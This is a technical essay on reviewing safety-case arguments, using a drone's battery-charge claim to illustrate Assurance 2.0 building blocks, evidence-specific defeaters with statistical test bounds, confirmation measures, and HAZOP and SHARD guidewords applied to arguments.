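With argumentation schemes, a reviewer has to recognise the form of an argument somebody else has written. The alternative is to restrict authors to a few forms. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analyses the structure of real safety cases and derives a set of standard steps for claims-argument-evidence, one of the two common notations for drawing a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach allows only five kinds of step.

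Blocks generally come with a side-claim, an extra sub-claim that states the condition under which the step is valid. Call the claim C, its sub-claims S1 to Sn and the side-claim W. The author then has to justify this statement:

If W, then (if S1 and S2 and … and Sn, then C).

If W is false, the statement no longer gives any reason to believe C, even when every S is true. A reviewer can therefore raise a doubt about the inference just by negating W. C could still be true, but it would need another argument, or at least a repaired one.

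| Block | What the author does | Side-claim | Negated, as a doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list of parts, hazards, periods and so on | The list is complete, and if the claim holds for each item it holds for the whole | Something is missing, or the items interact |
| Substitution | Argues from one property or model to another | The two are equivalent in the relevant respects, or a sound theory connects them | They differ in a way that matters |
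| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | The precise claim covers what the vague one meant | It leaves part of the meaning out |
| Calculation | Computes one value from others | The conditions for using the formula hold | The formula doesn't apply here |
| Evidence incorporation | Turns an observation into a claim about what somebody measured | The measurement is trustworthy and concerns the real system | The instrument, the procedure or the tested item was wrong |

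The three steps of the original battery argument fit these blocks once someone separates each measurement from what it means. The monitor displays 90 per cent, and concluding that the battery is 90 per cent charged is a further step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, call the first the measured claim and the second the useful claim, and put a substitution between them. Calibration belongs in the substitution or in the side-claim below it, depending on how the author words them. Comparing 90 with 60 is a calculation, and it is valid only if both are percentages of the same capacity. A reviewer with the fallacy list found this problem as an ambiguity in "per cent", but an author using blocks would have to write the condition down and support it.

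### The battery claim as a decomposition

Suppose the author argues that the drone has enough charge because four things are in order:

- The battery is at least 80 per cent charged.
- It has kept at least 70 per cent of its original capacity.
- The monitor reads the charge correctly.
- The mission uses no more than 60 per cent of a new battery.

Part of the side-claim is that only these four matter. A reviewer can look for a counterexample by assuming all four are true and trying to describe a flight that still fails for lack of power. A connector could shake loose, or the battery could come off. The pilot could miss a waypoint and go back for it, so the flight would use more than the 60 per cent that the planned mission uses. These doubts were hard to find with the fallacy list. Finding them this way still depends on the reviewer's knowledge, but it is easier to imagine a failed flight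 than to guess what evidence is missing.

The argument also works only if the four sub-claims can be judged separately, and with these limits they can't be. A battery charged to 80 per cent, with 70 per cent of its original capacity, holds 56 per cent of the energy in a fully charged new one, and the route may use 60 per cent. Every sub-claim is then true, but the drone can still run out of power. The author could fix this by replacing the first two limits with a single limit on the energy in the battery.

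The sub-claims may also fail from a common cause. If the monitor estimates the battery's capacity as well as its charge, one calibration error can make both figures wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from software, where an argument treats the protection of each program's memory and the protection of its running time separately, although the same part of the operating system may enforce both.

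Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest ways to put numbers on a step like this, which show how much depends on the side-claim. If a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four sub-claims and in the side-claim, multiplying the five figures gives 77 per cent confidence in the claim, assuming they are independent. Adding up the doubts instead, five times 5 per cent, gives a lower limit of 75 per cent without that assumption. If the reviewer is only 80 per cent confident in the side-claim that the list is complete, the two results fall to 65 and 60 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such figures cautiously, because an earlier study of 12 methods for calculating confidence found that all of them could give implausible results. They apply their own methods only to arguments they already consider sound.

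### The battery claim as a substitution

The author might instead test the battery in a workshop. A technician discharges it at a steady rate at 20 degrees and finds that it delivers 85 per cent as much energy as a new one. Starting at 90 per cent charge, it would therefore deliver about 76 per cent of a new battery's full energy, and the route uses 60 per cent.

The claim now depends on a substitution, from how the battery behaves on the bench to how it behaves in the air. The side-claim is that the bench test represents the flight. To negate it, a reviewer lists the differences between the bench test and the flight and asks whether each one affects the delivered energy. The motors draw bursts of current when the drone climbs or corrects for a gust, while the bench test drew a steady current. The air may be near freezing. Vibration in flight probably doesn't affect the energy much but could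 affect the connector.

The difference can also come from the passage of time. In their first paper on Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test result is correct, that had been validated only on the previous version of a system. Before treating this as strong evidence, a reviewer needs to ask whether the requirements have changed since. If they have, even slightly, the validation shows nothing about the oracle's verdicts on the changed requirements. A bench test done last spring has the same weakness if the battery has since been charged another hundred times.

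Once a reviewer has confirmed such a doubt, the author has two ways to repair a step that has only one sub-claim. The author can add support underneath, for example a second bench test with bursts of current at zero degrees. Alternatively, the author can accept that the existing test supports a weaker claim, such as "enough charge above 10 degrees", and add a separate argument above it for colder days. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the second option leaves the original argument mostly unchanged, which can be an advantage.

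### Misfits, mixtures and stock answers

A reviewer has to classify a step correctly to know which questions to ask, and a step can belong to more than one type. The drone's logs are historical data, but if the operator flew the route to see whether the drone could manage it, they are also validation tests. A reviewer who classified them only as validation tests would not be prompted to ask whether anything has changed since, which is one of the questions for historical data. Here the reviewer could easily ask both sets, eight questions in all. Some steps fit no scheme, and Yuan and Kelly described their list as unfinished, with arguments from reused components and from developers' experience among those still to add.

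With building blocks, the author classifies each step, so the reviewer doesn't have to. But the author also writes the side-claim, and an author who believes that four conditions are enough will write "these four are enough". Most existing safety cases aren't built from blocks, so a reviewer would have to redraw the argument first, and could easily repair a gap in it without noticing.

Real arguments also combine several schemes in one sentence. "The manufacturer's tests show that the battery keeps 80 per cent of its capacity" appeals to an expert, cites tests, and applies the results from the tested batteries to this one. A reviewer who stops at the first scheme that fits will miss the questions for the other two. Answers can also introduce new schemes. Yuan and Kelly suggest answering the question about a formal proof by appealing to the analysts' experience. This is an argument from authority,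 so Walton's six questions then apply to the analysts. The paper gives no rule for when to stop asking questions.

Neither method comes with evidence that it helps reviewers find more defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby mention "some success" in training several groups of engineers and managers in their ideas, but give no figures. Because there are only five blocks, they expect that somebody could list the likely defeaters for each and apply them systematically, perhaps automatically. That seems plausible, but it is unclear how specific such a list could be.

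Reviewers who ask general questions also tend to get general answers. Yuan and Kelly propose that engineers answer doubts about whether a hazard list is complete by pointing to their experience and to standard techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that evidence of a well-accepted method, applied diligently, might settle the side-claim of a decomposition over hazards. The Nimrod's safety team could have given that answer. Gohar and colleagues warn of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more thoroughly examined than it is, and they want a written rationale for every defeater, especially when somebody dismisses it.

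Steps without a defeater are also a problem. In the software for Assurance 2.0, reviewers attach a defeater to any step they disagree with, and a step without one counts as agreed, even if nobody has read it.

A reviewer can prevent general answers by refusing any that nobody could check. If the reviewer asks whether anything has changed since the logged flights, the operator may say "nothing significant". If the operator instead has to write that the drone has had the same motors, propellers and camera since the first logged flight, someone can look at the maintenance record and find that the propellers were replaced.

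## What can go wrong with each common kind of evidence?

Every branch of a safety argument ends in evidence, and each kind of evidence tends to go wrong in its own ways, so a reviewer can keep a list of typical defeaters for each kind. A maintenance record, for example, may be wrong because a mechanic fitted new propellers to a drone and forgot to record it, or recorded it against another drone.

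Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, suggest asking of any item whether evidence of its type can support the claim, whether this particular item can, and whether people can trust it. For example, a bench test can show how much energy a drone's battery holds, but it is the wrong type of evidence for how often pilots miss waypoints. The test can't support the energy claim either if the technician tested a different battery, and people can't trust the result if the meter was faulty.

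The tables below cover seven kinds of evidence, with a question to expose each defeater. The last column gives the basis for each entry. "Accident" or "study" means that somebody has documented a case, "calculation" means that the problem follows from the mathematics, and "judgement" means that engineers regard it as a risk but don't cite a case. Later sections cover further doubts about machine-learning components and evaluations of frontier AI models.

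### Testing

Suppose the drone has software that compares the battery's charge with what the mission needs and blocks take-off if the charge is too low. The software's test results are evidence for the battery claim. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives six ways software tests can fail to support a claim, and the table applies them to this software.

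| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the test cases leave out part of the requirement, such as the flight home | Which safety requirement does each test case check? | Judgement |
| Unless nobody tested some kinds of mission | Which conditions occur in use but not in the tests? | Calculation |
| Unless the test oracle accepts wrong answers | Who worked out the right answer for each test, and how? | Judgement |
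| Unless the testers skipped steps | What record shows what the testers actually did? | Judgement |
| Unless the tested version is not the one that flies | Do the version and all its settings match those on the drone? | Accident (A400M) |
| Unless someone lost or altered results before the analysis | Are there as many results as there were tests? | Judgement |

Hawkins and colleagues offer the six as examples and cite no incidents. The accident in the table comes from *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019), which attributes the crash of an A400M military transport aircraft to corrupted calibration parameters in its software. Tests run with good parameters can't reveal that somebody later loaded bad ones.

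### What 300 passed tests show

Imperfect coverage can matter much more than it seems. Engineers call each occasion on which the software has to act a demand. Here a demand is a request to take off, and a failure is a wrong approval. If the software fails each demand with probability p, and demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.049 for p = 0.01 and n = 300. Software that fails once in 100 demands, or more often, would therefore pass all 300 tests less than 5 per cent of the time. Engineers therefore say that 300 tests without a failure support a failure probability below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

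The number of failure-free tests needed is about three times the number of demands per failure that the claim allows. Koopman and colleagues get the same ratio for self-driving cars. American drivers covered about 85 million miles per death in 2016, so a self-driving car would need 255 million test miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. One death during the tests would raise the requirement to 403 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to 535 million.

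The calculation assumes that the oracle is perfect and that testers select each case with the same probability as it has in real use (*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*). The model in *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) also assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the failure probability is the same on every demand.

Suppose that one real mission in five takes place in freezing weather and that all 300 tests used warm batteries. The tests show nothing about cold missions. In the worst case the software wrongly approves all of them, and the bound on its failure probability becomes:

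0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208

That is about 0.21, or 21 times the figure in the claim. More warm tests would hardly help, because the cold missions alone contribute 0.20. Thirty cold tests without a failure would help a great deal, since they would bring the bound for cold missions down to about 0.095 and the total to about 0.03. (The confidence falls too, to at least 90 per cent, because the total now relies on two separate 95 per cent bounds.)

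A reviewer can find mismatches between testing and real use by asking for the operational profile, which *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) defines as a set of classes of demand with a probability for each. Without one, nobody knows whether the tests match real use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give a general method for correcting the bound on failure probability when the test profile differs from the operational profile.

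Thirty tests run on one afternoon with one battery may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) contains a theorem for checking how well confidence based on the tests holds up when their independence is in doubt.

Test failures are another problem, because a team that fixes a fault may want to restart its test count from zero. Koopman and colleagues say a team relying on field testing alone has to restart, because a fix can introduce a new fault. But according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing.

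In the drone example, the stricter rule depends on when the failure happens. With one failure included, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 473 tests in total. If the tenth test fails, 463 more are needed, while a restart requires only 299. If the 250th test fails, 223 more are needed, so the restart is stricter. An assessor can work out both numbers and ask for the larger.

### Would the evidence look the same if the claim were false?

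A list of defeaters for testing won't cover everything that could have gone wrong with a particular test. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a more general question from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that studies how far evidence supports a claim. The reviewer asks how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

Suppose a test of the take-off software has a 0.95 probability of passing if the software is sound. It also has a 0.60 probability of passing if the software is unsound, because most of the test missions were so short that almost any battery would do. A reviewer who starts out 50 per cent sure that the software is sound sees the test pass and should now believe it with this probability:

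(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61

Passing a test that sound software nearly always passes has raised the reviewer's confidence in the claim only from 50 to 61 per cent. A reviewer who was already 95 per cent sure would end at 97 per cent. Nearly all of that confidence predates the test, so the high figure does not mean that the test strongly supports the claim.

Confirmation measures separate what the evidence contributed from what the reviewer already believed. I. J. Good used the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of the evidence if the claim is true and its likelihood if the claim is false, here 0.95 / 0.60. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two likelihoods by their sum. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.35 / 1.55, or about 0.23. Both measures are zero when the two likelihoods are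 equal, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim.

The 0.60 is the useful figure for a search because the reviewer has to explain it by asking what else could have produced the pass. Perhaps the missions were too short, or the oracle used the same formula as the software and so made the same mistake. The testers may have repeated failed runs until they passed. Each answer is a possible defeater, and most suggest a check. If the testers rule out enough of these explanations to bring the 0.60 down to 0.05, the same pass raises the reviewer's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent.

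Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on these measures in most cases and suggest "low", "medium" and "high" instead. That seems right, since the 0.60 is a guess and the reasons behind it are more useful than the number. Several test passes also can't simply be added up, since two tests that share an oracle can both pass because of one error in it.

When there is no evidence at all, Hawkins and colleagues suggest similarly asking how likely it is that the missing analysis would reveal a problem. Nobody has measured the drone's battery in the cold, for example, and a measurement would quite probably show a loss of capacity. That gap deserves attention before one where a bad result is unlikely.

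### Formal proof

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Analysts use proofs to try to show their absence, at least for one property, by demonstrating mathematically that a program, or a model of it, has that property for every input.

| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the specification is wrong | Could a system meet this specification and still be dangerous? | Accident (Warsaw) |
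| Unless the mathematical model differs from the installed program | What connects the model to the code on the drone? | Judgement |
| Unless an assumption about the hardware or the inputs fails | What does the proof take for granted, and who checked it? | Judgement |
| Unless the right answer comes too late | Does the proof cover timing as well as correctness? | Judgement |
| Unless the proof tool has a fault | Has a different tool checked the proof? | Judgement |

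Suppose analysts prove that the take-off software never approves a mission when the displayed charge is below what the route needs. Even if the proof is correct, the drone could run out of power because the monitor that supplies the displayed charge is out of calibration. The best place to look for defeaters in a proof is usually its assumptions. Koopman and colleagues make the same point about proofs that a self-driving car can handle unusual situations, since an unusual situation may break one of the proof's assumptions.

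### Simulation

Simulation is a way to see how a system behaves in more conditions than anyone could afford to try, including dangerous ones.

| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the simulated battery behaves differently from a real one | Which real flights has somebody compared with simulated ones? | Judgement |
| Unless the scenarios leave out a situation that matters | Where did the list of scenarios come from? | Judgement |
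| Unless the mix of scenarios differs from real use | How did the team turn the pass rate into a failure rate? | Calculation |
| Unless the developers fixed the software until it passed these particular runs | Did it then pass scenarios that they had not used before? | Judgement |
| Unless the simulation idealises something that goes wrong in reality | Which parts and people behave perfectly in the simulation? | Judgement |

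Koopman and colleagues stress that even testers with a perfect simulator must still decide what to simulate. By their reasoning, simulation doesn't reduce the number of miles that somebody must drive to observe rare events, though ordinary cars can collect many of those miles. Test teams also include rare events more often than they occur in real traffic. This is a good way to find faults, but the pass rate then no longer estimates how often the system fails on the road.

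The last question in the table is useful for the battery claim. A simulated drone flies the planned route exactly, so it never uses battery power going back for a missed waypoint. A reviewer who asks who behaves perfectly in the simulation will think of the pilot fairly quickly.

### Field history

Yuan and Kelly's argument from historical data uses field history as evidence. Engineers often call a system with a long, good record "proven in use".

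| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the new use differs from the old one | Which limits of the old use does the new one exceed? | Accident (Ariane 5) |
| Unless people didn't report minor failures | What does it cost somebody to report one? | Accident (Nimrod) |
| Unless the system has changed since | How much of the record comes after the last change? | Accident (Nimrod) |
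| Unless operators avoided the difficult situations | When did the pilots decide not to fly? | Judgement |
| Unless the team stopped counting failures that it had explained | Which failures did the team exclude, and why? | Judgement |
| Unless the record is too short | How likely is a clean record of this length if the claim is false? | Calculation |

The Ariane 5 entry comes from *Proven In Use* (2019), another extract from the work of Koopman and colleagues. The argument for reusing Ariane 4's inertial navigation system in Ariane 5 was its record on the earlier rocket. The engineers avoided requalifying the component by leaving in a function that Ariane 5 didn't need, and this contributed to the rocket's failure.

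Under-reporting of failures is hard to spot because it is more likely when a system handles failures well. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) explains that reporting takes effort, and people have little reason to do it when a backup took over and nothing bad happened. A drone with two batteries could have a long record of flights logged as clean even though one battery had failed during some of them.

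Human skill can also hide problems. If pilots keep the drone on the ground in strong wind, their logs will show modest battery use. If the operator then replaces the pilots with automatic flights on a fixed schedule, the logs will no longer represent the drone's flights.

The question about the length of the record would have been useful for the Nimrod, whose safety team relied on 30 years of flying. If the chance of such a fire in the fleet had been one in 100 each year, the probability of 30 years without one would still have been 0.74, so a clean record would have been weak evidence that the fleet was safe.

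### Hazard analysis

Safety cases use a hazard analysis as evidence that a list of hazards and their causes is complete.

| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless a hazard is missing from the list | Did people who operate and maintain the system take part? | Accident (Nimrod) |
| Unless the analysts dismissed a combination of events as not credible | Which combinations did they rule out, and on what grounds? | Accident (Warsaw) |
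| Unless the analysis describes a different system from the real one | Who has compared it with the system as built? | Accident (Nimrod) |
| Unless the analysts overlooked what the software could contribute | How could each program help to cause each hazard? | Judgement |
| Unless someone found a hazard and then lost track of it | Who is responsible for each open entry? | Accident (Nimrod) |

The Warsaw entry needs some caution. Kelly, in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, lists the factors that combined in the 1993 landing: heavy rain, standing water on the runway, a wind that veered from crosswind to tailwind, no warning of the change from air traffic control, and a touchdown far along the runway. He suggests that this combination may not have seemed credible beforehand, but that isn't a record of somebody considering it and ruling it out.

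The same thing can happen to the drone in much milder conditions. The ageing battery in the expert's example still held 72 per cent of a new one's full charge, and the route uses 60 per cent. Cold that removes a tenth of the battery's charge leaves about 65 per cent, and a headwind that adds a tenth to consumption raises the requirement to 66. The drone has enough charge for each condition alone but not for all three together, so an analyst who considers them one at a time will find nothing wrong.

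Two doctoral theses from York describe how hard it is to judge such analyses. Sun (2012), in *Establishing Confidence in Safety Assessment Evidence*, found too little guidance on evaluating the models behind them, although safety cases often rely on those models. Leong (2018), in *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment*, adds that engineers rarely keep good track of known uncertainties over the life of a system.

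The software entry comes from Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*. Their standard argument addresses each identified way the software could contribute to a hazard, but they warn that the earlier analysis of the whole system may have missed some.

### Expert review

A review is meant to show that competent people examined something and found no serious error. Hawkins and Kelly distinguish review from analysis, which someone else can repeat with the same result. A review is subjective and can't directly show that a system meets a requirement.

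| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the reviewer didn't read the material | Which documents did the reviewer read and comment on? | Accident (Nimrod) |
| Unless a second reviewer would have found other problems | Did anyone else review it separately? | Study |
| Unless the reviewer knew too little about the subject | What has the reviewer worked on that resembles this? | Judgement |
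| Unless the reviewer had an interest in approving it | Who chose and paid the reviewer? | Judgement |
| Unless the reviewer saw a different version | Which version does the review report name? | Judgement |

In a small study by Greenwell and colleagues, two readers often flagged different fallacies in the same safety cases. Walton's questions about expert opinion also apply to a favourable review, since it is an expert's opinion.

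Asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false also works well for reviews. If a battery specialist has approved all of the last 50 documents she reviewed, she might well approve a flawed one, so her approval is weak evidence. Approval from a specialist who has sent several documents back is stronger evidence.

### Compliance with a process standard

Many safety cases include evidence that the team followed a recognised standard. This is meant to show that the team worked with discipline and so was less likely to make serious mistakes.

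| Defeater | Question that exposes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the standard doesn't suit this kind of system | What systems did its authors have in mind? | Judgement |
| Unless the standard assumes something that is missing here | Which problems does it leave to a human operator? | Judgement |
| Unless nobody has shown that the standard is adequate | Who outside the company has examined it? | Judgement |
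| Unless the required documents don't bear on the claim | Which claim does each document support? | Judgement |
| Unless the team complied only on paper | Did anybody watch the work being done? | Judgement |

Standards collect the experience of earlier projects. In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby considers them effective in conservative fields but probably less effective where technology changes faster than experience can accumulate.

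A change in use can also undermine an old assessment. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, point to vehicle parts whose assessment assumed that a driver would handle a failure. In a car without a driver, the automation has to handle it. The drone has a similar problem if its battery monitor meets a standard that relies on a pilot to notice an implausible reading.

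Koopman and colleagues are wary of in-house guidelines because they haven't had the public scrutiny of a published standard. They also note that the reply "this standard has produced safe systems before" is an argument from field history, so the questions about field history apply to it too.

Even full compliance with a standard can leave doubt. DO-178B, a standard for aviation software, requires developers to determine the longest time a program can take to run. Graydon points out in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that nobody can do this beyond any doubt. Compliance may also be irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. A certificate that the drone's battery is safe to ship by air doesn't show whether it holds enough charge for the mission.

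### Where these lists come from

Of the 37 entries in the seven tables, 23 rest on judgement, including all of those for process standards. Ten come from only four accidents, with six from the Nimrod alone. The accidents show that a problem can happen and can matter, but not how often it happens, and people matched them to these categories after the event. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, reviewed past aviation projects and found reason to question current assurance approaches. His abstract mentions delays and retained risks as consequences, but these aren't evidence for particular defeaters.

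The closest published catalogue of problems by kind of evidence is a table by Hawkins and Kelly. It gives the role and limitations of testing, analysis, review and field experience for different types of claim. They present it as an example and leave some of it unfinished. They based it on engineering judgement and report "encouraging results" from case studies, but give no figures.

The extracts above come from *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019). Koopman, Kane and Black collected its pitfalls from good and bad safety arguments they had seen, mainly for self-driving road vehicles, but readers can't check which arguments or how many. Gohar and colleagues' "evidence validity" category covers some of the same pitfalls in less detail. Their later paper on defeater cards adds an open repository of documented defeaters, which others can extend. They based the card format on 46 papers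 and tried it on two case studies, but haven't yet tested it with users.

For testing, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that engineers develop a single theory, separate from any one safety case, of everything that can make a test campaign unsound. Reviewers could then examine that theory thoroughly, and engineers could cite it in later safety cases instead of writing a new short list of problems for each one.

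Even a complete theory of what can go wrong with evidence would help only where a safety case cites some, and the battery argument cites none about how the battery is fastened.

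## How are hazard-analysis guidewords applied to an argument?

Engineers looking for hazards in a chemical plant also have to find things nobody wrote down, because their drawings show how the plant should work but not most of the ways it could go wrong.

The best-known guideword method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which the British chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the Ministry of Defence, ICI had found that the quality of its reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. Other chemical companies took up the method after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people.

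### How a HAZOP works

*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes the usual procedure for analysing a plant's hazards with guidewords. About six people meet, including the plant's designers, the engineers who will install it, operators, maintainers and at least one outside expert. They choose the flow in one pipe, note its important properties, such as pressure and temperature, and apply a fixed set of guidewords to each property.

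| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intended result happens | Nothing flows |
| More | Too much of something | The pressure is too high |
| Less | Too little of something | The temperature is too low |
| As well as | The intended result, plus something extra | There is water in the oil |
| Part of | Only some of the intended result | One ingredient of a mixture is missing |
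| Reverse | The opposite of the intended result | The liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something different from the intended result | The plant is starting up or under maintenance |

A guideword and a property together give a deviation, such as "more pressure". For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences, considers what protection the design already has, and decides whether to recommend a change before moving on to the next pipe.

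ASEMS Online uses the example of a tanker that pumps fuel to a ship through a hose. "No flow" could happen if somebody left the pump's inlet valve closed. The pump would then run dry, and might break and leak fuel into the sea. The existing protections are the operators' training and a stop button, and the recommendation in the example log is a device that switches the pump off when it runs dry. "Reverse flow" could happen if fuel siphons back when somebody disconnects the hose, so the recommendation is a non-return valve. The cause under "more flow" is a burst hose or pipe. That is a loose reading of "more", since a burst hose doesn't deliver more fuel to the ship, but it leads to a recommendation for a spill plan.

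Pumfrey adapted HAZOP to software and called the result SHARD, short for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. The analysts follow information instead of liquid. They treat each flow as a service that delivers a piece of information, with a particular value, at a particular time. SHARD has five guidewords for the ways this can fail, and the examples here concern the drone's monitor sending the battery level to the pilot:

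- Omission: the level never arrives.
- Commission: a message arrives when none was due, such as a repeat of an old reading.
- Early: the level arrives before the pilot's display is ready for it.
- Late: the level arrives after the pilot has decided to carry on.
- Value: the level is wrong.

Pumfrey began with a larger table of more precise guidewords, which depended on the type of data and how the software transmitted it. A team of five tried the table on an aircraft subsystem and found that it hindered more than it helped. They spent a lot of time arguing over and revising the words. Pumfrey concluded that guidewords are mostly useful as "discussion starters", and that a team should be free to interpret them.

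### Seven guidewords and the battery claim

Guidewords apply to the parts of a claim. The claim that the drone has enough charge to complete its mission compares the charge with the mission, so the table applies seven guidewords to each. "Early" and "late" come from SHARD and the rest from HAZOP. An entry is useful if it adds a doubt that somebody could check, redundant if another entry already covers that doubt, and meaningless if the deviation couldn't make the claim false.

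| Guideword | Applied to the charge | Applied to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| No | Useful: unless no power reaches the motors because the battery or a connector comes loose | Meaningless: a drone that stays on the ground needs no charge |
| More | Meaningless: extra charge can't make the claim false | Useful: unless the drone flies further than planned, for example back to a missed waypoint |
| Less | Useful: unless the battery holds less than the monitor shows | Meaningless: a shorter mission needs less charge |
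| Part of | Useful: unless the drone can use only part of the charge, because its software lands it when 20 per cent is left | Useful: unless the logged 60 per cent covers only the flight out |
| Other than | Useful: unless somebody has swapped the battery since the reading | Redundant: a different route matters only if it uses more charge (see "more") |
| Early | Useful: unless the pilot reads the monitor too early and the battery loses charge before take-off | Redundant: taking off before the battery is charged means less charge (see "less") |
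| Late | Redundant: if the display lags, the battery holds less than it shows (see "less") | Redundant: a delayed take-off has the same effect as an early reading |

Seven of the 14 entries are useful, four are redundant and three are meaningless. The readings are a matter of judgement, so another reviewer would probably get different numbers. Nobody would have known beforehand which seven to skip. For example, "more" is useless when applied to the charge but reveals the missed waypoint when applied to the mission.

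The guidewords found both doubts that the fallacy list missed, the loose battery and the missed waypoint. They also raised a new doubt, about the landing software, which matters for the ageing battery in the expert's example. That battery held 72 per cent of a new one's full charge. If the software keeps back a fifth of the old battery's capacity, which is 16 per cent of a new battery's, only 56 per cent is left for a route that uses 60, and the drone would land before finishing it.

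### Are these defeaters or causes of a hazard?

Six of the seven useful doubts are ways the drone could run short of power. Any competent hazard analysis of a drone would include loss of power in flight and should already list these causes. The seventh is that the logged 60 per cent may cover only the flight out.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), safety researchers at NASA, raise this objection about defeaters in general in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, a critique of using language models on safety cases. They note that the published examples of defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions or contributions to them, such as a power failure. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds to the system safety analysis or replaces it, and whether it is worth the cost.

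The published examples partly support them. Several in Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy describe problems with the drone or its surroundings: radio interference, a short circuit that damages the transmitter, deliberate jamming, and random turbulence. If an engineer has already analysed these and added protection against them, a reviewer who writes them next to a claim is only repeating part of the hazard log.

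A reviewer who finds a failure cause should therefore first look it up in the hazard log. If it is there with adequate controls, the safety case can cite the entry. If the entry is still open, or somebody rated it without good grounds, the reviewer has a defeater for any claim that relies on it, as with the Nimrod's hot duct. If the cause isn't in the log, it should be added, and its absence is a reason to doubt the claim that the log is complete. The Nimrod's fuel valve would have been an example. In the last two cases the argument review gives a reason to doubt a claim, although the cause itself belongs to the hazard analysis.

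Other doubts don't belong in a hazard log. One way to recognise them is to ask whether the doubt could be true of a drone that always lands with plenty of charge left. That rules out a loose battery. But the flight logs could leave out every flight the pilot cut short, which would make them poor evidence that the drone can fly the route, even if it can. Similarly, two supporting tests could turn out to be one test reported twice. A hazard analyst looks for what could make the drone run out of power, and so has no reason to record either problem.

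### Guidewords for the steps of an argument

Reviewers can find doubts of this second kind by applying guidewords to the argument instead of to the drone. Hawkins and Kelly did this in 2009 with a deviation analysis of the six-step method, a standard procedure for writing an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments and still cites the six-step method as guidance. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the way of supporting it is a "strategy", and an item of evidence is a "solution".

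Hawkins and Kelly took each step of an argument and asked how it could deviate from what it should be, to find where uncertainty can enter. The results are assurance deficits, which a reviewer can turn into defeaters. The table applies the idea to the drone's battery argument. Its entries are illustrations and do not come from Hawkins and Kelly's analysis.

| Step | Guideword | Doubt about the battery argument |
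|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the goal | Other than | Unless the claim above this one requires the drone to reach a safe landing place from any point, and not just to finish its mission |
| 2. State the basis for the goal | No | Unless nobody has stated the weather and load for which the claim holds |
| 3. Choose a strategy | Less | Unless 60 per cent is what an average flight uses, so the argument supports only a typical flight |
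| 4. State the basis for the strategy | No | Unless nobody has explained why past flights are a guide to today's |
| 5. Divide the goal into sub-goals | Part of | Unless a sub-claim is missing, namely that both percentages refer to the same capacity |
| 6. Identify the evidence | Other than | Unless the calibration certificate carries another monitor's serial number |

All six could be true of a drone that is in no danger or of one that runs out of power halfway home, and the argument gives no way to tell which. The first row is probably the most important, because no amount of support for the battery claim would fix it. Everything below the claim might be sound, and the claim might still not adequately support the rest of the safety case.

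An analyst can apply several guidewords to each step. Applying "early" to the evidence might reveal that the certificate is older than the monitor's last repair. Applying "as well as" to the goal might show that the claim covers two missions, only one of which appears in the logs.

Pumfrey's advice for SHARD suggests how a reviewer could organise this:

1. Fix one version of the argument, and review only that version.
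2. Start at the top claim and work down. Pumfrey has analysts start from a system's outputs, because if an output can't do harm, the parts that feed only that output need little attention. The top claim is the argument's output.
3. Write down what the element is supposed to do before applying any guideword to it.
4. Record each doubt as a full sentence. A note of the guideword alone is not enough, since the next reader may interpret the word differently.
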